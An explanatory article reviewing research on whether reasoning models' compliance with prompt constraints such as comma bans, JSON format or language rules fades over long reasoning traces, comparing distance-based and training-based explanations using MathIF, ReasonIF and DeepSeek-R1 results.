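# Decay of instruction adherence over long reasoning traces

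## What it means for an instruction to lose its hold during reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out working before they answer. The working can run to thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Some researchers suspect that an instruction in the prompt weakens as this text accumulates, so the model follows it at first and breaks it later. This matters because people use prompts to set the language of the working, cap its cost or keep it in a format that other software can read.

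A prompt might begin with a competition-style problem that asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1, and end with the rule "In your entire response, refrain from the use of any commas."

The model reads this prompt and then writes one token at a time, computing each from all the text before it. It writes one marker to open its working and another to close it. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, call the text between the markers the reasoning trace and everything after it the main response. In the example, the trace would hold the squaring, the false starts and the checks, and the main response might be a single line giving the sum as (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. Trace length is the number of tokens in the trace, while position is the number of tokens the model has written before a given point. If the trace runs to 8,000 tokens, the one-line answer comes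 8,000 tokens after the rule.

The rule against commas is harder to follow than it looks. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes part of a trace for this same problem, from a model given no rule about punctuation. The first sentence has a comma right after the equation, and a later line reads "Wait, wait. Wait." The model's reasoning normally uses commas, so obeying the rule means repeatedly departing from its usual style.

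The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that produced that trace, also shows where long traces come from. DeepSeek-AI had the model attempt each training question 16 times, scored the attempts, and adjusted the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely. The score gave equal weight to whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning appeared between the required markers, and nothing else about the reasoning counted. Over the training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses steadily lengthened even though length earned no reward.

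Outcome-only reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer and ignores how the trace reads. Developers can add other rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, so DeepSeek also rewarded its successor, DeepSeek-R1, for the share of words in the target language. The published reward has no similar term for punctuation.

### Constraints that a program can check

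A constraint is a requirement in the prompt on the form or content of the text. Many constraints are hard to judge. Two readers may disagree about whether an answer has "a funny tone", and a language model used as a judge makes its own errors. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using only instructions that a short program can verify. Its benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction, including the no-commas instruction. Most later tests of instruction following in reasoning models reuse its wordings, its checking method or both.

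One of these is MathIF, a benchmark that attaches IFEval-style constraints to 420 mathematics problems. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*. The comma check in their public code, *MathIF*, is a one-line search that fails a text if it finds a comma anywhere, including in a coordinate pair or a number such as 1,000. This makes it a strict test for mathematical writing. A text with one comma gets the same mark as a text with five hundred, and the mark does not record where the first comma fell.

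In IFEval, Zhou and colleagues ran a loose check alongside the strict one. The loose check tries the text again without its formatting marks, its first line or its last line, and passes it if any version passes. A text that opens with "Sure, here it is:" would fail the no-commas rule under strict scoring but might pass under loose scoring. However, loose scoring can also pass texts that really did break a rule.

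An evaluator must also choose how to score a prompt with several constraints. Suppose the example prompt also asks the model to finish with the exact phrase "Any other questions?", and the main response has no commas but omits the phrase. A whole-prompt score, which requires every constraint to hold, gives this response zero, while a single-constraint score gives it one half. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported that GPT-4 satisfied 76.89% of whole prompts and 83.57% of single instructions. Fu and colleagues call these two scores hard accuracy and soft accuracy.

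The choice of what to count as one unit can reverse a finding. Qwen3-14B, the model with the highest overall compliance in the MathIF tests, satisfied 63.57% of prompts that had one constraint. When prompts had three constraints, it satisfied all three in only 47.86% of prompts, but it satisfied 76.90% of the individual constraints. Adding constraints therefore appears to lower compliance if researchers count whole prompts and raise it if they count single constraints. Part of the rise probably comes from the mix of constraints, since the three-constraint prompts lean heavily on keywords, which are fairly easy to include. Any compliance rate, meaning the share of texts, or of stated parts of texts, that satisfy a constraint, similarly depends on what the researchers counted as one unit.

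### Four kinds of constraint

IFEval groups its instructions by subject, such as keywords, punctuation and letter case. Sorting them by when the model has to act on them is more useful for studying decay, because extra length affects these groups differently.

Some constraints prohibit something throughout the text, such as commas or certain words. A single slip anywhere violates the constraint, so a longer text has more places to fail.

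Other instructions fix the style or language of the whole text, such as all capital letters, all lowercase, or French only. These also apply at every token, but the text already written may help sustain them. After a thousand words in French, the most natural next word is French. If the model had started in English, the earlier text would make it harder to switch to French.

A third group consists of requirements that apply at one place, such as a title, a postscript or a closing phrase. The closing phrase is the most relevant to decay, because the model must write it when the prompt is farthest away. Keyword requirements fit this group only loosely, because a model can mention "condition" three times anywhere in the text, and a longer text makes that easier.

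A reasoning trace that exceeds a word limit violates the instruction by being long, whether or not the instruction's hold has weakened. If researchers average compliance with maximum trace lengths together with compliance with other constraints, they build in a link between length and failure.

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) found that adding an arithmetic problem to a prompt with a formatting constraint affected compliance with some kinds of constraint much more than others. Compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 in both o4-mini and Llama-3.3-70B. Compliance with a no-commas rule fell by 11 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 and did not change in the other two. Each type had only six test items, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. Mittal tested the effect of added tasks and did not measure trace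 length.

Mittal's explanation is that a ban can be enforced at every token, whereas a closing phrase depends on one moment hundreds of tokens after the instruction. That is plausible, but every token is also a chance to break the ban. The ranking also doesn't always hold. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found the opposite over the turns of a conversation. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, while its compliance with a requirement to include a given code stayed at 100%.

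### Obedience in the trace and obedience after it

People discussing this subject often conflate whether the trace itself obeys the constraint with whether the main response obeys it after a long trace.

In the example, a model might fill its trace with commas and then give a one-line answer without any. A user who sees only the answer would be satisfied, but it is unclear whether the model has obeyed, because "your entire response" could include the trace. Kwon and colleagues removed the ambiguity by rewording the rule to begin "When reasoning". They also ran a parallel version that applied the same constraints to reasoning written in the main response. Across six types of instruction, six open models complied 15.6% of the time in their traces and 57.3% of the time in their main responses.

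A low score for traces is not necessarily evidence of a low score for main responses, or vice versa. The MathIF results appear to concern main responses, because the scoring script seems to discard everything up to the marker that closes the trace before it checks for commas. However, Fu and colleagues stopped generation at 16,384 tokens. When a model hits that limit before closing its trace, the script has no marker to cut at and would check the unfinished trace instead. Some of the longest outputs may therefore have failed because of commas in the trace.

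The two questions also involve different distances. Within a trace, the gap between the rule and the current word starts small and grows with every token. In the main response, the gap already spans the whole trace at the first word. Prompt layout also changes the distance slightly. The MathIF code puts the constraint after the problem, right next to the trace, while Kwon and colleagues put it before the question. A theory based on distance has to predict what happens in both the trace and the main response, whereas a theory based on reasoning habits might apply only to the trace.

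### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The idea that instructions decay over a long trace contains three separate claims.

- The length claim: longer traces comply less often than shorter ones.
- The position claim: within one trace, early parts comply more than late parts.
- The distance claim: the cause is the growing distance from the instruction.

The length claim is the easiest to test, since it needs only outputs sorted by length. Fu and colleagues sorted the outputs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B into six groups per model by trace length, and compliance declined from the shorter groups to the longer ones. That supports the length claim for those models, up to the 16,384-token limit. It doesn't directly test the position claim, because each output received one mark for all the text the script checked.

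The length claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that every stretch of 100 tokens carries the same 1% risk of a first comma throughout the trace. The slip rate, meaning the chance that the next stretch breaks a constraint that has held so far, is then constant. But a trace of 1,000 tokens stays free of commas about 90% of the time, and a trace of 10,000 tokens about 37%. Longer traces comply less often even though the rule has as much force at the end as at the start.

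Differences between problems can produce the same pattern. An easy equation might need only a short trace in plain sentences, while a hard counting problem might need a long one full of ordered pairs and lists of cases, which make commas likely from the opening lines. Plotted together, these traces would show compliance falling with length, even if no single trace got worse as it went along.

Slips can also cluster near the end of a trace because of what the model is writing there, not because of its distance from the instruction. For example, a model told to avoid commas may begin with algebra, which needs few of them, and end by listing cases and checking them one by one. To show that distance is responsible, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the task and the surrounding text as similar as possible.

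A model can also break an instruction from the start, in which case there is no decay. Kwon and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1 answering 10 + 5 under a rule to reason in fewer than five words. The trace opens with "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which already breaks the rule. The main response, 15, is correct. A score for the whole trace does not distinguish a model that obeyed for 5,000 tokens and then slipped from one that never obeyed.

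There are three competing explanations for the failures. Fu and colleagues favor the distance view, in which a longer trace puts more text between the constraint and the answer, which may dilute the model's attention to the constraint. Kwon and colleagues suggest the training view, in which reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers while developers paid little attention to the traces, so models never learned to follow instructions in traces of any length. The third view is that length mostly accompanies failure without causing it, because hard problems lead to both long traces and broken rules, and a longer text has more places to break a rule.

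## The view that distance from the prompt weakens instructions

According to the distance view, an instruction loses influence as the model writes more text after it. A language model chooses each token using attention, which gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to one. When a user states the rule against commas once, each token the model writes moves that rule one place further back. If recent tokens generally get more weight than old ones, the rule affects the next word less after 8,000 tokens than it did at the start, and eventually the model's tendency to use commas outweighs it.

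The first two steps are close to arithmetic, but a model can undo them by restating the rule in its trace. DeepSeek-R1, for example, opened a trace by mentioning the five-word limit it was already breaking. A model that keeps repeating the rule is never far from it, so the argument applies best to traces that mention the rule only early or not at all.

The step about recent text has some direct support. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) examines how much of a prompt remains in a model's internal state as the model generates tokens. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, this loss of the prompt appeared after only 0.3 to 1 billion tokens of training text, and putting extra weight on the prompt removed or reversed it. The early onset suggests that models pick up the tendency from ordinary text, long before anyone trains them to reason. However, Pythia-160m is about a quarter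 the size of the smallest model in the MathIF tests, and its developers never trained it to follow instructions.

The last step, from weaker influence to broken rules, is the least secure, because a rule can lose half its influence and still be followed if it started with more than it needed. Gamage proposes that the model breaks a ban once the ban's share of the model's attention falls below what it takes to override the default behavior. By turn 25, a ban stated at turn 2 shares that attention with 23 turns of other text. If Gamage is right, compliance should hold for a while and then fail, sooner for rules that go against stronger habits.

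Recent text can also help a model follow a rule. A model that has written 5,000 tokens without a comma has that text to continue from. Gamage considers a similar effect in conversations, where a code that the model must include appears in each reply and serves as an example for the next one, while obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no example to copy. Gamage accepts that this partly explains why requirements outlast bans, but argues that it can't explain why bans weaken as the conversation gets longer, or why they weaken more in some models than in others.

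A required closing phrase has even less support from the preceding text, because nothing there reinforces the rule before the model has to write the phrase. This fits the steep losses Mittal measured for closing phrases. The distance view is therefore most convincing for rules that the recent text does not reinforce, and much less convincing for a rule to reason in French once the trace is in French.

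### Where the idea came from

This idea predates reasoning models. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program scored the reply from 0 to 1.

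The researchers wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between two copies of a model. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went by, and gradually adopted the other copy's instruction. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The researchers ruled out the other copy's instruction as the cause of the drift by running conversations in which that copy had no system prompt.

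Li and colleagues then measured how much attention went to the system prompt. They tracked one attention head (one of the many units that assign attention weights) in LLaMA2-7B across 12 conversations. The system prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between turns but stayed nearly flat while the model was writing a reply. They report that falling attention and drift occurred together, and hypothesize that the fading attention causes the drift.

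Li and colleagues saw almost no loss within a single turn, when the model reads only its own output. A reasoning trace is also a single turn of this kind, which makes the idea harder to extend to reasoning. They explain the result by proving, for a simplified model, that the text a model generates stays close to its starting text in the model's internal representation, while another speaker's words can move it away. If the same holds over long traces, distance alone should do little to weaken instructions.

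The distance view may not hold for long reasoning traces. LLaMA2-7B can handle only 4,096 tokens in total, so none of its replies came near the length of an 8,000-token trace. Li and colleagues, whose work started the distance view, also gave an early form of the rival explanation by ultimately attributing the drift to training. Developers had trained chatbots to continue text or respond in single exchanges, but people then used them in long conversations.

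A single long output resembles a reasoning trace more closely than a conversation does. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) tested models on writing texts of up to 500 sections, some of which had to meet a constraint. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 kept to the constraints in texts of 5 to 50 sections. At 500 sections, no model produced more than 40 of the 100 constrained sections correctly, and Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 produced fewer correct ones than they had at 200. These counts suggest decay within one output, but they also fall when a model stops early. A model that stops at section 150 misses every constrained section after that point, whether or not it has forgotten the constraint.

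### The MathIF benchmark

MathIF provides the main evidence for the distance view in reasoning models. Fu and colleagues used 15 kinds of constraint in its 420 prompts. The constraints cover response length, wording (such as keywords, forbidden words or the language), format (such as bullet points, capital letters or commas) and how the response opens or closes. Of the prompts, 140 have one constraint, 140 have two and 140 have three. The researchers removed combinations that clash, such as all capitals with all lowercase, and sampled 30 pairs and 15 triples from the rest.

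Fu and colleagues tested 23 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on math problems from five sources. They took 90 problems each from GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad, and all 60 from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, is the easiest of the five, and AIME is the hardest.

The best model, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint in only 50.71% of prompts, and the worst, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, in 7.62%. The table gives results for seven of the models, and its last two columns show the share of prompts in which each model satisfied every constraint on the easiest and hardest problems.

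| Model | Whole prompts (%) | Single constraints (%) | GSM8K only (%) | AIME only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.71 | 67.06 | 71.11 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.05 | 61.43 | 66.67 | 21.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 | 62.82 | 73.33 | 18.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.43 | 61.07 | 55.56 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.86 | 50.44 | 36.67 | 13.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.14 | 44.04 | 41.11 | 15.00 |
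| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.62 | 21.39 | 8.89 | 8.33 |

Model size explains only part of the variation in performance. Qwen3-4B did better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is more than 15 times as large, and Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-14B.

Constraints also made most models worse at mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 59.76% of the problems without constraints and 36.43% with them, even though it satisfied all the constraints in fewer than a quarter of prompts. Accuracy could hardly have fallen that far if the model had simply lost track of the constraints. They evidently affected its output at some point, although the effect may have come early in the trace and then faded.

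### Compliance by trace length

The central finding for the distance view is that compliance fell as traces grew longer, measured across six bins of trace length in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B. The fall appeared both in the score for whole prompts and in the score for single constraints.

Fu and colleagues number the six bins from short to long but do not give the token counts that separate them, so the results don't show the length at which compliance begins to drop. If the bins are equal in size, each holds about 70 outputs per model, and a compliance rate of 44% in one bin has a margin of error of around 12 points. The *Math-IF Dataset Card* by Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), which accompanies a later reuse of the benchmark, warns that the benchmark's modest size can make very fine-grained comparisons noisy. Still, noise alone is unlikely to produce a consistent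 decline in three separate models.

A larger concern is that the bins contain different math problems. Qwen3-32B followed every instruction in a prompt 73.33% of the time on GSM8K and 18.33% of the time on AIME. AIME's contest problems usually need longer traces, so the long bins probably contain many of them. This is consistent with both the distance view and the view that length merely accompanies difficulty.

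The benchmark also lacks a baseline for accidental compliance. One prompt forbids the words "respectively" and "strategy", which most short answers would leave out anyway. A longer main response is more likely to include one of them by chance, and harder problems may well call for longer main responses. The public *MathIF* code runs the problems without constraints to compare mathematical accuracy, but the scoring script gives those outputs a placeholder mark for compliance instead of checking them. Without that check, there is no way to know how much of the decline would have happened without the rules.

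### What the script does with unfinished outputs

The 16,384-token limit matters most for the longest bin, because the script seems to score an unfinished trace as if it were the main response. A trace that stops in mid-sentence fails rules that require a closing phrase or quotation marks around the response, and ordinary mathematical working fails a ban on commas or a rule to write in lowercase. But 16,000 tokens of mathematics will easily satisfy a requirement to use the word "equation" at least twice. An unfinished output would therefore pass some keyword constraints and fail most other constraints, however much the prompt still influenced the model.

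An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the longest bin has 70 outputs, 20 of them hit the limit and fail, and the other 50 comply 44% of the time. The bin would score 31%, a drop of 13 points with no change in how well the model follows instructions when it finishes.

Fu and colleagues do not report how many outputs hit the limit. Their public code omits the step that sorted outputs into bins, so it is unclear whether unfinished traces were put in the longest bin or excluded. Cut-offs could exaggerate the decline in the longest bins, but they can't easily explain a decline among the shorter ones, where outputs were well below the limit. Rescoring only the finished outputs would show how much the cut-offs matter.

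The same quirk probably distorts some of the overall scores. A few models, including Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, do not mark off their reasoning from their answer. The three of these in the published results have the lowest whole-prompt scores of all 23 models. Fu and colleagues suggest that blurring the boundary between reasoning and answer weakens instruction adherence. A simpler explanation is that the script had no marker to cut at, so it checked these models' full output against the instructions, while for other models it checked only the main response.

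Fu and colleagues are inconsistent about how confidently they name distance as the cause. They call it "one possible explanation" where they report the bins, but "likely" in their introduction. The bins support only the weaker wording, because trace length, problem difficulty and cut-offs all vary together. Their experiments that compared training methods, deliberately changed trace lengths and repeated the constraint after the trace come closer to testing a cause. When the paper appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026, its abstract still reported that adherence often degrades as outputs get longer, without giving a reason.

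### What the distance view predicts

If distance from the prompt weakens a rule, the slip rate should rise with position, so a model should be more likely to break the rule in the 100 tokens after token 9,000 than in the 100 after token 1,000. The rival explanations predict different timing. If models never learned to obey rules while reasoning, compliance in the trace should be poor from the start, with no particular reason to get worse. If length only accompanies difficulty, the slip rate should stay roughly flat across stretches with similar content.

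Scores for whole traces can't show whether slips become more likely with distance from the prompt. In the earlier example of a constant slip rate, about 37% of 10,000-token traces stay free of commas, and 62% of first slips fall in the first half of the trace. If the rate instead climbs steadily from 0.2% in the first 100 tokens to 1.8% in the last 100, about 37% of traces still stay free of commas, but only 41% of first slips fall in the first half. A researcher would have to record where the first comma appears to see any difference.

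If distance from the prompt weakens instructions, a model should also comply less often in its main response after a longer trace on the same problem, because the response begins only after the trace ends. The problem must be the same because otherwise the comparison has the same weakness as the MathIF bins.

The view also predicts that repeating the rule near the current token should restore much of its effect. A reminder in the trace should help much less if the model had never learned to obey while reasoning, and it would not make a hard problem any easier. This prediction is a less clear test of the view than the one about timing, however, because repetition also adds emphasis, which might help at any distance.

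*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* reports that boosting attention to the instruction tended to raise adherence in multi-turn conversations. But a boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant boost of the same average size. If growing distance were the main problem, the growing boost should have worked better.

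## The view that training never taught models to obey while reasoning

On the training view, instructions have a weak effect on reasoning because reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers but not obedience in the trace. A model trained this way would be as likely to break a ban on commas after 20 tokens as after 8,000. If a boost to the prompt that grows with the text works no better than a constant one, the instruction may have been weak from the start of the trace.

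### Why the reward misses the trace

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the training in enough detail to show where the gap arises. The algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the 16 attempts at each question with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes that attempt more or less likely:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

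Suppose a question comes with a ban on commas, and two attempts reach the right answer, one with no commas and one with 200. Both get the same score and so the same advantage, and the update favors them equally. If a third attempt avoids commas but gets the answer wrong, the update makes that attempt less likely, including its comma-free style.

Training can spread habits that help with the answer, whether or not they suit the user. Over DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, words such as "wait", "however" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" and "however" usually come with a comma, so using them more could break an instruction to avoid commas. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) argues that, in reasoning models generally, this kind of training favors traces that help produce correct answers but doesn't ensure that the trace is a valid derivation of the answer. A reward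 based only on the answer doesn't check the trace's punctuation either.

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1 to follow instructions, but mostly in its answers. On IFEval, DeepSeek-R1-Zero followed every instruction in 46.6% of prompts, and the finished DeepSeek-R1 did so in 83.3%. DeepSeek-AI links this improvement to instruction-following data in the final stages of training. In those stages, the helpfulness reward covered only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning trace, but it concerned safety rather than format.

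DeepSeek-AI also fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 reasoning examples, after removing traces that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This probably taught the model a fairly uniform style of trace. *DeepSeek-R1* prints three sample traces from the fine-tuning data, and all three have a comma after the first word. One begins "Alright, so" and the other two begin "Okay, I need". A model that opens the same way breaks a ban on commas almost immediately, at the point in the trace closest to the rule.

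### The same rule in two places

Kwon and colleagues designed ReasonIF to compare obedience in the trace with obedience in the main response. They took 300 questions from GSM8K, the AMC and AIME mathematics contests, and two science question sets, ARC-Challenge (school level) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate level). They paired each question with one instruction, drawn from six types.

| Instruction | Questions | What it requires |
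|---|---|---|
| Language | 52 | Reason only in a named language, one of seven |
| Word limit | 53 | Stay under a set number of words |
| Disclaimer | 49 | End with an exact phrase, such as "THIS REASONING WAS PRODUCED BY AI" |
| JSON | 47 | Wrap the reasoning in JSON, a data format that programs can read |
| Uppercase | 43 | Reason in English, in capital letters only |
| No commas | 56 | Use no commas |

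The researchers ran every question twice on each model, applying the rule once to the trace and once to reasoning written between special tags in the main response. The six open models ranged from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and each could write up to 16,384 tokens.

On average, the models complied 15.6% of the time in their traces and 57.3% of the time in their main responses. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distance view, because the main response is farther from the rule. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which had the highest score for main responses, complied 78.7% of the time there and 25.0% of the time in its traces. Its gap was much wider on GSM8K (69.8 percentage points) than on AIME (26.2 points). GSM8K problems generally need only short traces, so long reasoning is unlikely to have caused the failures there.

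However, the reasoning trace and the main response differ in more than their place in the output. By the time a model writes its main response, it has already solved the problem and can leave out the dead ends. A shorter, tidier text has fewer places to break a rule. The model may also have restated the rule in its trace, which puts the rule closer to the response. Both effects would raise the scores for main responses even if training had treated traces and responses alike.

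Another possibility is that the models did not know which text the rule covered. Kwon and colleagues tried a prompt that named the markers around the trace and told the model to reason only between them. In the three models they tested, this made no significant difference to compliance in the trace.

A low word-limit score may reflect a model's usual trace length as well as its disobedience. Kwon and colleagues set each limit at the 20th percentile of the word counts that GPT-OSS-120B produced without any instruction, so that model would satisfy about a fifth of the limits even if it ignored them. GPT-OSS-120B usually writes the shortest traces of the six models, so the others would have to shorten theirs by more to comply.

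### Why a score of zero leaves nothing to decay

None of the six models satisfied the uppercase or JSON instruction in its trace on any of the 43 uppercase questions or 47 JSON questions, a total of 540 traces. The models could produce the format in their main responses, where GPT-OSS-120B, for example, satisfied 75% of the JSON instructions.

Adherence can only decay if the model followed the instruction at first. A score for whole traces can't show by itself that a model never did, but 112 of the 300 questions come from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the easier sources. If the models had started reasoning in capitals and gradually stopped, at least a few of the short traces on these questions should have ended before the first lapse.

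The JSON rule is an even clearer example because it applies to the whole trace. A trace that begins "Okay, I need to" breaks the rule at its first word, and the model can't repair it later. Compliance among these traces would be zero at every length, so sorting them by length wouldn't show whether instructions weaken with distance.

The results for the other four instructions are more compatible with decay. A model that passes the comma test in a quarter of its traces might follow the rule for a while in the others before breaking it. The disclaimer has to appear at the end of the trace, so both views predict that a model will often omit it. The zeros are strong evidence of early failure under two rules, but they don't establish when models fail under the other four.

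### DeepSeek-R1's perfect score on language

Models followed instructions poorly in their reasoning traces, except for instructions about which language to use. Every model scored above 27% on these, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 100%. But 14 of the 52 language instructions ask for English, so a model that always reasoned in English regardless of the instruction would score about 27%.

DeepSeek-R1's score is more interesting because DeepSeek-AI rewarded the model for keeping its traces in one language. The reward was the share of words in the target language, so a 1,000-word trace with 900 such words would get a reward of 0.9. Unlike a reward for the final answer, this one depends on the wording of the trace.

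*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that when the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained without this reward, its language consistency steadily worsened as reinforcement learning went on. With the reward, language consistency stayed stable, performance in mathematics was about the same, and performance in coding was slightly worse. In this case, reinforcement learning without a reward for the trace weakened the language consistency that the model already had.

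The reward probably helped DeepSeek-R1 follow ReasonIF's language instructions, but neither DeepSeek-AI nor Kwon and colleagues tested this. The reward favors keeping to a target language, which is not quite the same as obeying a request for a particular one. DeepSeek-AI warns that the model may reason in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese. Yet 32 of the 52 ReasonIF instructions ask for French, Arabic, Russian, Spanish or Hindi, and DeepSeek-R1 followed all of them. Perhaps the explicit request determined the language of the first sentence, and the model's habit of not mixing languages kept the rest of its reasoning in that language.

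The distance view can partly explain this score, since a trace that starts in French is more likely to continue in French. But it does not explain why DeepSeek-R1 switched to the language so reliably. Running the same prompts on DeepSeek-R1-Zero would help test whether the language reward was responsible, because it shares DeepSeek-R1's base model but never received that reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also missed several other stages of training, so the comparison would not completely isolate the reward's effect.

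DeepSeek-R1 does much worse with a rule that its published rewards don't cover. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found that it struggled to keep its reasoning within a token budget stated in the prompt. They also ran a small training experiment that rewarded staying within budget, and the results suggested a trade-off between compliance and accuracy. This could help explain the gap in training, since a developer who cares mainly about correct answers may not want to give up accuracy for reasoning that follows instructions.

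### What different training methods do to compliance

ReasonIF compares finished models, whose training differs in many ways. Fu and colleagues studied the effect of training more directly. They trained four Qwen2.5 models by several methods and tested each version on MathIF.

They did supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts, on about 18,000 mathematical traces from another reasoning model, QwQ-32B. They kept only traces that led to correct answers and were at most 8,192 tokens long. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. One version added a format reward of 0.1 if the model included the markers that separate the trace from the answer. The table shows the share of prompts for which each model satisfied every constraint.

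| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.00 | 15.95 | 9.28 | 9.76 |
| Fine-tuning on long traces | 7.86 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 8.09 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.86 | 7.62 | 7.14 | 8.57 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 9.52 | 10.48 | 8.33 | 7.85 |
| Reinforcement learning with format reward | 10.95 | 14.52 | 7.62 | 7.86 |

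Qwen2.5-7B shows the clearest effect. After fine-tuning on long traces, the number of prompts it fully satisfied fell from 67 to 33 out of 420, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Reinforcement learning alone reduced the number to 44. The same training raised the model's average accuracy in mathematics from 13.59% to 23.10% with fine-tuning and to 28.39% with reinforcement learning alone.

The other three models changed by at most nine prompts. Eleven of their twelve changes were downward, which may indicate a small real effect, although the comparisons share only three starting scores. All four models also started with low compliance. Their names suggest they are base models, without the usual training to follow instructions, so their compliance had little room to fall. Fine-tuning a model that already followed most instructions would have been a more informative test.

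The format reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 44 prompts to 61, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can teach obedience. The reward was for writing the markers around the trace, not for following the user's constraints. The MathIF script seems to check only the text after the closing marker, so a model that learned to write that marker could score higher without following instructions any better. This can't explain every result in the table, because the fine-tuned models had presumably learned the markers too and still scored poorly.

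DeepSeek-AI's results also suggest that the harm to main responses isn't inevitable. The first round of reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, which focused on reasoning and included the language reward, raised the share of IFEval prompts that the model satisfied only from 71.7% to 72.0%. The next stage, which added fine-tuning on other kinds of task, raised it to 78.1%.

### Training also makes traces longer

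Supporters of the distance view can accept all the MathIF training results but attribute them to longer traces. Fine-tuning on traces of up to 8,192 tokens teaches a model to write long traces. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect even without a reward for length, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed. The trained model therefore puts more text between the rule and its main response, and its compliance may fall for that reason alone. The MathIF comparison does not separate the effect of this added distance from other effects of the training.

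One way to separate the effects of reward and length is to keep the reward fixed and vary the length. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had followed all the instructions in 17.14% of prompts, with different limits on response length. Compliance rose to 19.05% with a limit of 1,000 tokens and fell to 14.29% with a limit of 8,000. Both versions were rewarded only for correct answers, so the lack of a reward for obedience can't by itself explain why one improved and the other got worse. However, the difference is only 20 prompts out of 420, and the experiment, like the rest of MathIF, measures compliance in main responses rather than reasoning traces.

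The reply is much weaker for traces, because length could explain why a model breaks a rule at token 6,000 but not why it starts the trace in ordinary prose after a request for JSON. Missing training may cause most early failures in the trace, while distance may contribute to failures in the main response.

### Rewarding obedience in the trace

If missing rewards are the cause, adding them should help. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, tried this with Qwen3-32B and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA. They used GRPO but rewarded traces that satisfied their instructions. The training prompts used ReasonIF's six instruction types and questions from the same sources, but none of the test questions.

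They also tried a method based on small corrections. An editor, either a script or another language model, finds the first point where a trace breaks the rule and replaces the offending text, usually with one or two tokens. The model continues from the corrected text, and the process repeats until the trace complies. They then train the model to produce the corrections. The table shows compliance in the trace before and after each kind of training, averaged over three runs.

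| Instruction | Qwen3-32B: before (%) | With reward (%) | With edits (%) | Nemotron: before (%) | With reward (%) | With edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 0 | 38 | 96 | 0 | 0 | 91 |
| JSON | 0 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 | 99.5 |
| Language | 44 | 100 | 99 | 27 | 27 | 95 |
| Word limit | 0 | 65 | 99 | 13 | 8 | 93 |
| No commas | 26 | 97 | 99 | 4 | 36 | 100 |
| Disclaimer | 7 | 77 | 94 | 3 | 2 | 97 |
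| Overall | 13 | 64 | 97 | 8 | 13 | 96 |

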